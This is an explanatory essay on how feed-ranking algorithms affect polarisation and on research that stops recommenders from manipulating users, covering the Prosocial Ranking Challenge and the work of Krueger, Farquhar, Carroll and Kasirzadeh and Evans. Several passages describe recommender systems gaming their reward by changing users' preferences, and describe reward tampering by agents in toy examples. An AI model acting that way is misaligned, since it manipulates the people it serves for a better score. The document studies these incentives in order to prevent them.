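Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on opposing sides value. Ranking by total approval does not achieve this, because a post that one side loves and the other hates can score as well as a post that both sides like. Suppose Democrats rate one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans rate it 2, while a second post gets 3 and 4. Both posts average 3.5. A bridging ranker can score each post by the lower of its two ratings, which gives the first post 2 and the second 3.

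X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to posts, works on a similar principle, and Meta has used one as a signal for ranking comments. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested it on feeds alongside several other rankers. They invited researchers to submit designs, a panel of experts judged them, and the team chose three entries and added two of its own. The five rankers were:

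- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by how strongly they showed six qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but subtracted points for qualities such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
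- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would find valuable. It was the only one to use the lower-rating rule.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

The first two show how a social goal becomes a formula. Both used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded these two tests and has staff among the paper's authors. The second ranker's score was:

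score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Bridging" is the average of the six good qualities. "Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, and "toxicity" covers insults, threats and similar abuse. A post full of compassion for the writer's own side and fury at the other might get 0.7 for bridging, 0.8 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity. Subtracting half of the persuasion and toxicity figures gives it a score of 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.1. A calmer post with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for the same three measures scores 0.45. Uprank Bridging uses only the bridging measure, so it would rank the furious post above the calmer one.

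Such qualities are hard to measure. The team had also planned to reward nuance, but dropped the nuance classifier because it mostly responded to comment length.

### How the experiment worked

Participants installed a browser extension that altered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds at the same time. The extension sent the posts that each platform had already selected, usually about the first 50, to the researchers' server for changes. The platforms' engagement rankings therefore still determined most of what the rankers could use.

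The researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find a sample of 9,386 who kept the extension for at least a week, 2,729 of them in the control group. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants answered the last survey in mid-January, before anyone had used an altered feed for that long. The two Jigsaw-based rankers had started in early September and the other three in October. Only 3,739 people completed that survey, though people in the treatment groups were no more likely to drop out than those in the control group.

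Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which was significant at the 5% level. The measure combined how warmly people felt toward each party with how comfortable they were having friends from it. On the 100-degree warmth scale alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, but this was significant only at the 10% level.

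Two rankers had significant effects of their own. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations and Add News by 0.044. In the table, asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level, and changes in use are in minutes per day:

| Ranker | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Facebook use | X use | Reddit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
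| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates for polarisation are negative, which makes it less likely that the overall result was luck, but the result is still fragile. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance, and if the rankers had no effect on any of them, ten independent tests would produce at least one result significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. Among people who had not used X before the rankers started, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant, so the experiment does not establish an effect on Facebook or Reddit.

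According to the paper's abstract, bridging content can improve some outcomes for society, but Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the idea of bridging-based ranking, had the smallest effect on polarisation. It was not a strong test of the idea, because a language model estimated what the average Democrat and Republican would value and the team did not systematically check the estimates, whereas Community Notes uses ratings from real people. The experiment gives more support to penalising hostility, as Piccardi and colleagues did, though the two Jigsaw-based rankers did not differ significantly from each other.

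### Use and experience

Stray and colleagues report that the rankers together reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. These figures are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone, and may describe only those two. The simple average across all five rankers is a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X.

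The loss of 0.37 minutes is about 7% of the time participants spent on Facebook each day, which was only about five and a half minutes in the browsers that the researchers could observe. Kuaishou treated a far smaller change in watch time as large. The paper's subtitle promises less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which may be true of X but not of Facebook.

The rise on X is more surprising, because any change to X's algorithm should have reduced use if it already kept people there for as long as possible. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic instead increased use by about 16%. People also liked, shared and otherwise reacted to more posts, so they were probably not just scrolling longer to find something interesting. A platform in X's position could reduce hostility and gain engagement.

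People reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, when asked whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news is often upsetting and that people dislike having their assumptions challenged. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had no significant effect on reported experiences.

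Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on most other outcomes, including wellbeing, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how much the other party supports such violence. Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news, although that was its purpose. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

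### What effects this small are worth

A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to the 49th. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge started with an average gap of about 40 degrees between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other, and the rankers reduced it by about 1.5 degrees, or less than 4%. Stray and colleagues make the effect sound larger by comparing it with history. Americans' average gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so a 1.5-degree reduction undoes two and a half years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues similarly equate their effect with about three years.

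Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if platforms adopted such rankers. Their experiment could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Like the chronological-feed experiments, it also could not show how posting would change. Politicians and journalists might write more constructive posts if a whole platform rewarded such posts, and less polarised users might share fewer hostile ones.

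The point about phones is convincing. Participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in browsers with the extension, while about half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day, so for many of them the rankers changed less than a tenth of what they saw. The point about posting is plausible but untested, and the effect could be the opposite if writers learned to satisfy the classifiers without becoming any less divisive.

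Small effects can also be worth having if they last. A review that Stray and colleagues cite found that attempts to reduce polarisation narrowed the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but most were single sessions whose effects may not have lasted. A platform can run a ranking algorithm for years and apply it to all its users at once.

A critic can answer that such a small gain does not justify steering political content. Moral outrage is sometimes deserved. A ranker that penalised it in the summer of 2020 would probably have demoted many posts about police violence, and "opposition to bipartisanship" could describe any politician who refuses a bad compromise. It is also unclear whether affective polarisation does the damage people fear. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers find little evidence that it weakens support for democracy or encourages violence, and their own rankers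 did not change support for violence. The gap may also have narrowed partly because people felt cooler toward their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement.

Platforms already steer political content, which weakens the critic's argument. Twitter's engagement ranking promoted angry political tweets that its users said they valued less, and nobody had chosen that result on political grounds. Reducing the weight on whatever promotes such posts removes an existing influence on what people see, so it needs less justification than adding a new influence by choosing political posts for them, as Challenging Stereotypes did. In this experiment, Challenging Stereotypes made people's experience worse and had no significant effect on polarisation.

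Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic therefore has the strongest case of the five rankers. It reduced polarisation slightly, neither added nor removed posts, and did not significantly worsen people's experience. It also compares well with the chronological feeds tested in 2020, which reduced use more and left polarisation unchanged, although the experiments differed in participants, year and method.

### When a penalty for harm changes nothing

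These rankers penalised posts that were themselves hostile, so demoting the posts reduced people's exposure at once. A penalty is harder to design when the harm lies in what people go on to look for. In Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, researchers from Meta and two universities modelled a recommender that never shows harmful items. Its users can still find them elsewhere when they ignore its suggestions. The recommender's goal is:

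chance of a click − λ × chance of harm

where λ (lambda) sets how heavily harm counts against clicks. The chance of harm is the chance that the user ignores the recommendations, multiplied by the chance that they then choose something harmful.

Chee and colleagues prove that if people's preferences never change, the penalty doesn't affect what the system should recommend, however large λ is. Any click keeps the user away from harmful items, so maximising clicks also minimises harm.

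The conclusion can be badly wrong if recommendations change people. Imagine a video service that can recommend either cookery or extreme dieting to a user. Cookery gets a click 60% of the time and dieting 70%. When the user ignores the recommendations, they choose something harmful, such as a video promoting anorexia, 10% of the time. The developer sets λ at 10:

| | Chance of harm | Score |
|---|---|---|
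| Cookery | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.6 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.2 |
| Dieting, if tastes stay the same | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.7 − 10 × 0.03 = 0.4 |
| Dieting, if it doubles the user's interest in harmful videos | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.7 − 10 × 0.06 = 0.1 |

A system that assumes fixed tastes recommends dieting and appears to reduce harm, while one that accounts for changing tastes recommends cookery. The numbers in this example are invented, but Chee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated film recommendations using real ratings and treated some films as harmful based on parental guidance. Recommenders that accounted for changing tastes did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. The simulation assumed that people come to like whatever they choose, and the recommender was given this rule. On a real platform, the developer would have to work out how recommendations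 change people before the penalty could prevent this kind of harm.

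## Limiting how the system may influence people

A recommender with a better objective can still raise its score by changing the people whose reactions determine that score. In the earlier illustration, starting with ten right-wing posts polarised a moderately left-wing user, which raised the expected total over 30 posts from 9 clicks to 16. If the platform instead counted the posts that users judged worth seeing, and the probabilities were the same, polarising the user would still raise the score by the same amount. A penalty for hostile posts is less exposed to this problem because a classifier calculates it from the text, but the rest of the score still depends on the user.

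Krueger and colleagues describe this as a gap between ends and means, since an objective specifies only the ends. They point out that the gap can appear whenever a system learns from people's feedback, because the system can get better feedback by making people easier to satisfy. A constraint on influence limits the means. Most of the methods below try to remove the system's incentive to change people. Krueger and colleagues consider this better than giving the system an incentive to keep people as they are, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

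### Counting only the next response

The simplest method is to reward each recommendation only for the response that immediately follows it. In the 30-post illustration, this system shows only left-wing posts, so the expected number of clicks is nine and the user's opinions don't change. The platform loses seven clicks compared with the ten-post plan, but all seven came from polarising the user. A real platform would also lose some harmless engagement, such as the gain from ordering videos better within a session.

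The method works only if nothing else in the company's process rewards later effects, as population-based training does.

Even a recommender that really does count only the next response can have an incentive to influence people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe three effects of shortening the period over which a system counts rewards:

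- It rules out influence that takes longer than that period.
- It makes influence less profitable if the benefits come late. In their example, a user who dislikes conspiracy theories values the first one at −100, but it converts him, and he values each later one at +100. The running total is −100, then 0, then +100, so converting him pays only if the system counts at least three steps.
- It hides the long-term costs of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that counts only the next click will keep choosing clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it.

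According to the same paper, YouTube explored longer periods partly to avoid clickbait. The researchers also prove that a system that looks far enough ahead has an incentive to change a person if the changed person yields a higher average reward. The proof covers a simple class of models in which the change is permanent. A developer therefore can't find a period that is safe for every kind of influence.

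### Moving recommenders between groups of users

Krueger and colleagues propose a method called context swapping for developers who train many recommenders at once. Each recommender starts with its own group of users and moves to the next group after every step. If a recommender gives up clicks now to make a group more predictable, the next recommender assigned to that group benefits. Population-based training copies the recommenders that outperform their rivals, so one that helps a rival is less likely to be copied.

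The number of groups must exceed the number of steps between selections. Otherwise, a recommender could return to a group in time to benefit from having changed it. The groups must also not influence each other, but they probably would on a social network, where people in different groups can read and reply to each other.

Context swapping worked in the two unit tests described earlier. It reduced failures under population-based training almost to the rate seen in ordinary training. Q-learning passed every time, though it had sometimes failed without context swapping. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where systems still chose the wrong action up to 20% of the time.

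Swapping recommenders between groups of readers did not work in the simulated news recommender. Combined with population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the readers changed. The groups started out identical but became different over time, so the best recommendations for one group might not suit the next. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the simulation with small changes and got a worse result. Swapping at first slowed learning, and with it the change in readers' interests, but it later made the recommender more accurate and the readers changed more. The paper also notes that each recommender eventually returns to the same groups, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

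### Ignoring gains that come through changed opinions

A developer can also score recommendations by preferences that the system cannot change. The simplest version is the remedy discussed earlier, which rewards the system for the clicks that a model of the user's starting preferences predicts. In the illustration, the ten-post plan would then score 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.3 = 7, because the model still gives left-wing posts a 0.3 chance of a click after the user has become more polarised. The system would therefore show only left-wing posts, which scores 9.

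Farquhar and colleagues treat this as one case of a more general method, the path-specific objective. The name comes from causal diagrams, in which a recommendation can affect the reward along several paths. The method counts the effect along some paths and ignores the rest:

1. The developer decides which parts of the situation are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by manipulating them. A user's political beliefs are an example.
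2. The developer draws a diagram of how recommendations affect the delicate parts, the other parts and the reward.
3. The developer predicts how the delicate parts would develop by default. The prediction can hold them fixed, follow a known pattern of change, or simulate a trusted alternative such as random recommendations.
4. The system scores each possible recommendation by the reward it would bring if the delicate parts followed that default.

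In their first experiment, an artificial agent in a simple puzzle has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in, it takes the short path.

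If a recommender's developer updates the model of the user's preferences before each recommendation, the system can adapt when the user's interests change but still gain nothing by changing them itself. The developer would need some way to observe those preferences, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe.

They also tried the method in the simulated news recommender. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not readers' loyalty, because they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service. All three kinds of default slowed the change in readers' interests, reduced accuracy only a little, and added less than 15% to training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as they intended.

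The simulated readers still grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations therefore changed their interests, and accurate ones changed them more because they repeated the same topics. The method removes the reward for changing people, but people may still change, so Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only where conditions are "stable", meaning that accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political preferences might be stable, because these already withstand pressure from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because the algorithm moved people's opinions, possibly only as a side effect.

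The researchers give an example in which the most interesting content for someone with a particular view of the world also radicalises them. A recommender with a path-specific objective would keep showing it because it is interesting.

The method also needs a quantity that no experiment can measure beyond a single step, because nobody can let a recommendation affect a user while preventing it from affecting the user's opinions. A developer has to calculate this quantity in a simulation or rely on further assumptions.

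### Penalising the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a recommender would change its users' preferences and penalizing it for those changes. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how preferences develop. They then use the model to simulate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before any real person uses it.

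The next step is to decide which changes to penalise. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define good and bad changes. They list a few "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and penalise a recommender for moving users away from them. The safe shifts define a region within which they treat a recommender's behaviour as safe. They use two:

- The user's preferences stay as they were at the start.
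- The user's preferences develop as they would if the recommendations were random. Carroll and colleagues call this the "natural" shift.

During training, the system's reward for each item the user chooses is the sum of three values: how much the user values the item now, how much they would have valued it at the start, and how much they would value it after a natural shift in their preferences. An item that appeals to the user only because the system has changed them scores well on the first value and badly on the other two.

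The researchers tested four recommenders on simulated users. Two counted only the next response and two planned ahead by reinforcement learning, each with and without the penalty:

| | Next response only | Planning | Next response only, with penalty | Planning, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
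| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the planning recommender achieved the highest engagement by drawing users towards a narrow range of preferences. Its recommendations were worthless by the users' original standards. The short-horizon recommender, which counted only the next response, drew users in the same direction, but less strongly.

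The penalty reduced the planning recommender's engagement by 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the effect as slight. This left engagement 8% below that of the unpenalised recommender that counted only the next response. A company that cared only about engagement would therefore have no reason to combine planning with this penalty. The reasons to combine them are in the other two rows.

The figures above assume that the developer knows exactly how users' preferences change. With a model learned from 7,500 simulated histories instead, the penalised planner still had a true total of 15.52. The learned model was less reliable for inspecting a finished system. It ranked the two systems correctly but overestimated the total for the manipulative, unpenalised planner, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

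The researchers made the simulated users more predictable in some ranges of preference than in others, so that a system that planned ahead would benefit from manipulating them. They say that real people probably change in more complicated ways, and that a model might need much more data, and more varied data, to capture those changes.

### How large the penalty must be

The 30-post illustration shows how hard it is to set a penalty, even when the developer can measure the change perfectly. Suppose the system loses points in proportion to the rise in the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post. At a penalty of 16 per unit, a rise from 0.3 to 0.75 costs 16 × 0.45 = 7.2 points. The table compares plans that begin with different numbers of right-wing posts:

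| Right-wing posts first | Expected clicks | Rise in chance of a click | Score with a penalty of 16 | Score with a penalty of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 9.67 | 0.03 | 9.19 | 8.98 |
| 6 | 13.36 | 0.23 | 9.65 | 8.03 |
| 10 | 16.00 | 0.45 | 8.80 | 5.65 |

With a penalty of 16, the original ten-post plan scores lower than showing the user only what they already like. But the highest-scoring plan, at 9.65, includes six right-wing posts, so the system would still polarise the user, about half as much as before. A developer who tested only the ten-post plan might miss this and conclude that the penalty worked.

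Only a penalty above about 22.3 clicks per unit of change removes every such plan. The smallest plan, with one right-wing post, needs the largest penalty to remove. That post loses 0.2 clicks, but it raises the chance of a click on each of the remaining 29 posts by 0.03, which adds 0.87 clicks. The net gain is 0.67 clicks for a change of 0.03, or about 22.3 clicks per unit of change.

The necessary penalty also depends on how long the change lasts. If the system planned over 300 posts, that one right-wing post would produce a gain 299 times, and the penalty would have to exceed 292. A developer who chose a penalty by studying single sessions could make it far too weak for a system that plans over months.

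Measurement errors also weaken the penalty. If the developer's model detected only half of the change, a penalty of 23 would work like one of 11.5, and the best plan would start with nine right-wing posts. A very high penalty would protect against such errors but would also discourage harmless changes, such as the listener coming to enjoy jazz.

A fixed limit is an alternative to a penalty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which caps both the total change in a person's preferences and the change at any single step, measured against what would have happened under a baseline system. In the illustration, a simplified cap of 0.1 on the total rise would allow three right-wing posts. The system would show all three, because they increase the expected clicks to 11.1. A cap rules out large changes no matter how many clicks they would bring, but the system can still gain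 clicks by influencing people up to the limit.

### Telling natural change from induced change

All the methods that refer to a user's preferences have to distinguish natural changes in those preferences from changes the system caused. This is difficult because a record of clicks doesn't show why a person's preferences changed, and Kasirzadeh and Evans consider the problem unsolved.

Suppose a user clicks on sports posts with probability 0.3 and political posts with probability 0.05. A local election, rather than her feed, then gets her interested in politics, and her probability of clicking on a political post rises to 0.5. A recommender that scores posts by her old preferences will keep showing her sport. Over 30 posts, it will get 9 clicks on average, when political posts would have got 15. The company loses clicks, and the user sees less about an election she wants to follow.

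A recommender that counted a user's actual clicks and occasionally showed her a political post would soon detect a new interest in politics. But it would respond the same way if its own earlier recommendations had created that interest. Updating the model of her preferences therefore serves her better, but it also takes as given any change the system has caused in them.

A penalty measured from her starting preferences could make matters worse. The system would be penalized for a change it did not cause, and it could reduce the penalty by reversing that change, for example by showing her political posts so dull that she lost interest. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that actively keeps preferences static, so they added the natural shift as a second standard.

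Random recommendations are a poor baseline for how preferences would change naturally, because a month of reading random posts would also influence a person. Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how a user's preferences would develop if she could see and take in everything available, but nobody can collect such data. A chronological feed is another possible baseline, although it influences its readers too. Using one as a baseline would give a non-adaptive system a role even on a platform that keeps adaptation.

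Randomised experiments can separate the two kinds of change on average. If a platform randomly assigns people to two feeds, both groups live through the same election, so a lasting difference between their opinions must come from the feeds. The experiment on X worked this way. A company could use such a test to check whether its constraint was holding. However, the result is an average over many people and several weeks, and it measures one feed's influence only relative to the other's. It would not show why a particular user had started reading about politics, and a recommender would need that information before choosing her next post.

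### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

Reward tampering, mentioned earlier, is a similar problem in which a system interferes with its own reward function. For example, a cleaning robot that learns what its owner wants from spoken praise might discover that it can play a recording of that praise. The recording doesn't change what the owner wants. A developer can try to make the robot work towards what the owner would have said without the recording.

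Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender is different. Its reward rule stays the same, since a click earns a point whatever the user believes. But the user changes, and the user is part of the environment in which the system acts. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore classify user tampering as interference with how the environment responds.

Remedies for reward tampering assume that there is a correct standard that the system's actions do not alter, so the developer can try to protect the system's estimate of it. A user's opinions do not fit this assumption, because reading posts can change the opinions themselves. A polarised user's click accurately reflects what that user now wants. Most recommenders also record only behaviour and keep no explicit estimate of a user's opinions that a developer could protect.

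### Whose preferences should count

If recommendations can change what a person wants, the developer has to decide which of the person's preferences the system should serve. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight answers and finds a weakness in each:

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
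| Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier wishes, so the incentive to change people is even stronger |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into wishes they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to do better than that |
| Present ones, with a ban on any influence | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
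| Present ones, counting one step at a time | Allows quick forms of influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the developer considers correct | Requires someone to decide which set is correct |
| All those the person might come to have, each of which must favour the system over no system | Often allows only inaction |

A system that serves a person's starting preferences can still change that person for the worse, even though this looks like the safest choice because the system gains nothing by changing those preferences. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his starting preferences encourages him to become a poet. He comes to hate it, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

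Mathematics also cannot show which influence is legitimate. In the conspiracy example, most people would side with the user's original preferences. But if the same numbers described a student who finds language lessons tedious at first and later loves them, the system that changes the student would look like a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a new story can make the influence seem desirable.

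The last row of the table, their own proposal, is the most cautious. It allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer having the system to not having it. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing meets this condition. That might be acceptable for an optional assistant, but a feed has to put its posts in some order, and any order may influence people.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems might reach compromises most people find acceptable, since people already help friends and students whose wishes are changing without a complete theory of which wishes count. This seems right for a feed, where a developer could rule out the worst kinds of influence without settling every case. But someone has to choose the compromise, and a company that profits from engagement has an interest in which one is chosen.

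### Planning for everyone except the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining models so that the system could plan long-term for creators or society but not for users' engagement. The users' model would still have the most influence, because a commercial platform needs engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans have not tested the idea.

The proposal would remove the most direct incentive to tamper, but planning for creators could bring it back. If a model's reward is a creator's long-term income, the model can increase that reward by turning viewers into devoted fans. Kuaishou's method for building lasting relationships between viewers and creators shows that their interests are hard to separate. A model that planned to reduce polarisation would have an even more direct incentive to change users' opinions. Many people might welcome the result, but users would not have asked to be influenced. To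 prevent this, a developer would have to apply one of the other constraints to these models too.

### Tests on real users

Krueger, Farquhar, Carroll and their colleagues tested their methods only on simulated users. No published study appears to have tested context swapping, path-specific objectives or preference-shift penalties on real users, though companies may have run such tests privately.

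Recent research has taken other approaches. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) is a theoretical study that models people who protect themselves by sometimes ignoring recommendations. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews 24 studies that used simulations or A/B tests, in which a platform compares versions of its system. Seventeen of them changed how the model learns, but the studies aimed to correct bias in feedback loops, not to remove a system's incentive to change people.

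A real test would be difficult but possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that experimenting on people with a system that may manipulate them raises an ethical problem. A platform could avoid part of this problem by keeping its existing recommender for one group and adding a constraint for another, then surveying both groups' opinions over several months. The test could show whether the constraint reduced the recommender's influence and how much engagement fell.

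## Who sets the constraints, and whether they hold

Even a constraint that works in a test faces two objections. Whoever chooses a feed's social goal decides which speech the public sees more of, and it isn't obvious who has the right to do that. The constraint may also stop working once publishers, users or the company itself have a reason to evade it.

A developer who rules out harm must still choose a goal. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recommender barred from promoting false news still needs a way to choose among other stories. Values also conflict. For example, if a platform lets people say anything they like, others may feel threatened.

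Removing adaptation doesn't avoid the choice of who deserves attention either. A chronological feed favours people who post often, whereas "Quiet Posters", a popular feed on Bluesky, a social network where users can build feeds for each other, favours people who post little. Chronological order is easier to defend than a rule that rewards compassion or penalises outrage, because anyone can understand it and it ignores what a post says.

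### The company, the law or the people affected

At present, the company that runs a system usually sets its constraints. It has the data and the staff, and it can reverse a mistake quickly, but the public did not elect it and may suspect its motives. For example, when Facebook said it wanted a healthier feed, Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, took "healthy" as cover for showing people less conservative content, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents.

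Companies can also be reluctant to make such choices. In 2019 Facebook considered giving the angry-face reaction less weight than others. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article on internal documents, reports that one employee called anger a "core human emotion" and another pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Facebook decided against a worldwide change, and an employee later wrote that caution had won because the company did not try to distinguish between emotions. But keeping the weights equal was also a choice, made after Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts.

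Legislators have a better claim to speak for the public, and voters can remove them. But a governing party has an interest in which political posts people see. Legislators could reduce this conflict of interest by regulating the procedure and not the goal, for instance by requiring a company to publish its goal and test the effects without telling it which posts to favour.

People affected by the feed could also take part in the decision. Stray, Halevy and colleagues include non-users among those people, and list surveys, interviews and group deliberation as ways to consult them. They refined their own list of values for recommenders with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of about 100 organisations, which asked some 40 people from its membership to rate the values and then brought them together to discuss the list. The researchers did not present the list as universal. But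 40 people from organisations with an interest in recommenders can't speak for everyone a feed affects, and a platform with billions of users would find it hard to choose a group that could.

### Letting users choose

The remaining possibility is to let each user choose an algorithm. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, describe how this works on Bluesky:

1. Someone outside the company writes a program that selects and orders posts, and runs it on their own server.
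2. A user finds this custom feed through friends or a search, and pins it beside Bluesky's own feeds.
3. Each time the user opens the feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the program.
4. The program returns a ranked list of posts, which Bluesky displays.

Bluesky does not limit what the list contains. People can also build feeds without writing code, using tools such as Graze, which hosts thousands of feeds, many with tens of thousands of users.

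Greenwood and Garg built a Bluesky feed that shows posts about research papers from accounts the user follows, newest first. It doesn't learn from clicks, so its users have chosen a non-adaptive system. From its launch in March 2025 to mid-September, it averaged about 1,029 users a day. Roughly half of the people who tried it more than five times hardly came back after the first week, but the others were still using it almost as often 16 weeks later. One user wrote that Bluesky had become useful again for following research, after weeks of politics taking over the main feed.

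This is good evidence that some people will find a feed that suits them and keep using it, but weaker evidence about the general public, because the feed serves academics. Bluesky had over a million daily users in October 2025, so at most about one in a thousand used this feed.

König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, doubts that most people can control an algorithm well. They have to work out what they want and then translate it into settings, and research he cites finds that many people don't understand how platforms select content. Some studies found that people were more satisfied with controls that did nothing. König also worries that users would have to see themselves as a set of measurable preferences, much as the companies that monitor them already do. Choosing a finished feed on Bluesky is easier than setting weights, but users still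 have to trust the person who built it.

### People who are affected but do not choose

Letting users choose their feeds does little for people harmed by what others see. Jennifer Lawrence could not have stopped the spread of her stolen photographs by choosing a different feed. Someone who enjoys attacks on the other party can pick a feed full of them, and the effect on the public sphere is the same as if a company had picked it. The effect could be worse if the people most drawn to hostile posts are the ones who seek out such feeds.

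Users can also make choices that harm themselves. Stray, Halevy and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a user chooses to watch dieting videos, if it can infer that she has an eating disorder and research shows that such videos harm people with eating disorders.

Most people may never choose a feed. When the experiment on X began, about three-quarters of the participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Whoever sets the default therefore decides for many people, even on a platform that offers thousands of alternatives.

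Letting users choose what their feeds promote is a good answer to the complaint that a company is imposing its political taste, but a platform also needs minimum rules for every feed, such as a ban on promoting threats or stolen intimate pictures. Individual users can't set these rules, because the rules exist to protect people from other users' choices. Legislators have the best claim to set them, after hearing from the people they are meant to protect. For more ambitious goals, such as rewarding compassionate posts, a published default that users can switch off seems easier to justify than a mandatory rule.

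### Goodhart's law and Facebook's 2018 change

The second objection rests on Goodhart's law: when people use a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. The number of comments under a post might be a reasonable sign that friends are having a good conversation. But if a feed promotes posts that get comments, it will also promote posts that start fights. People who want an audience will then write more of those posts, and the number of comments will become a less reliable sign of good conversation.

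In January 2018, for example, Facebook announced that it would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that the News Feed would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends, and would rank friends and family above public content. Facebook expected some people to game the new ranking, and said it would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from finding relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

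The company also had a less public motive. Hagey and Horwitz report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

To measure "meaningful" interaction, Facebook used a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment or reshare | 30 |

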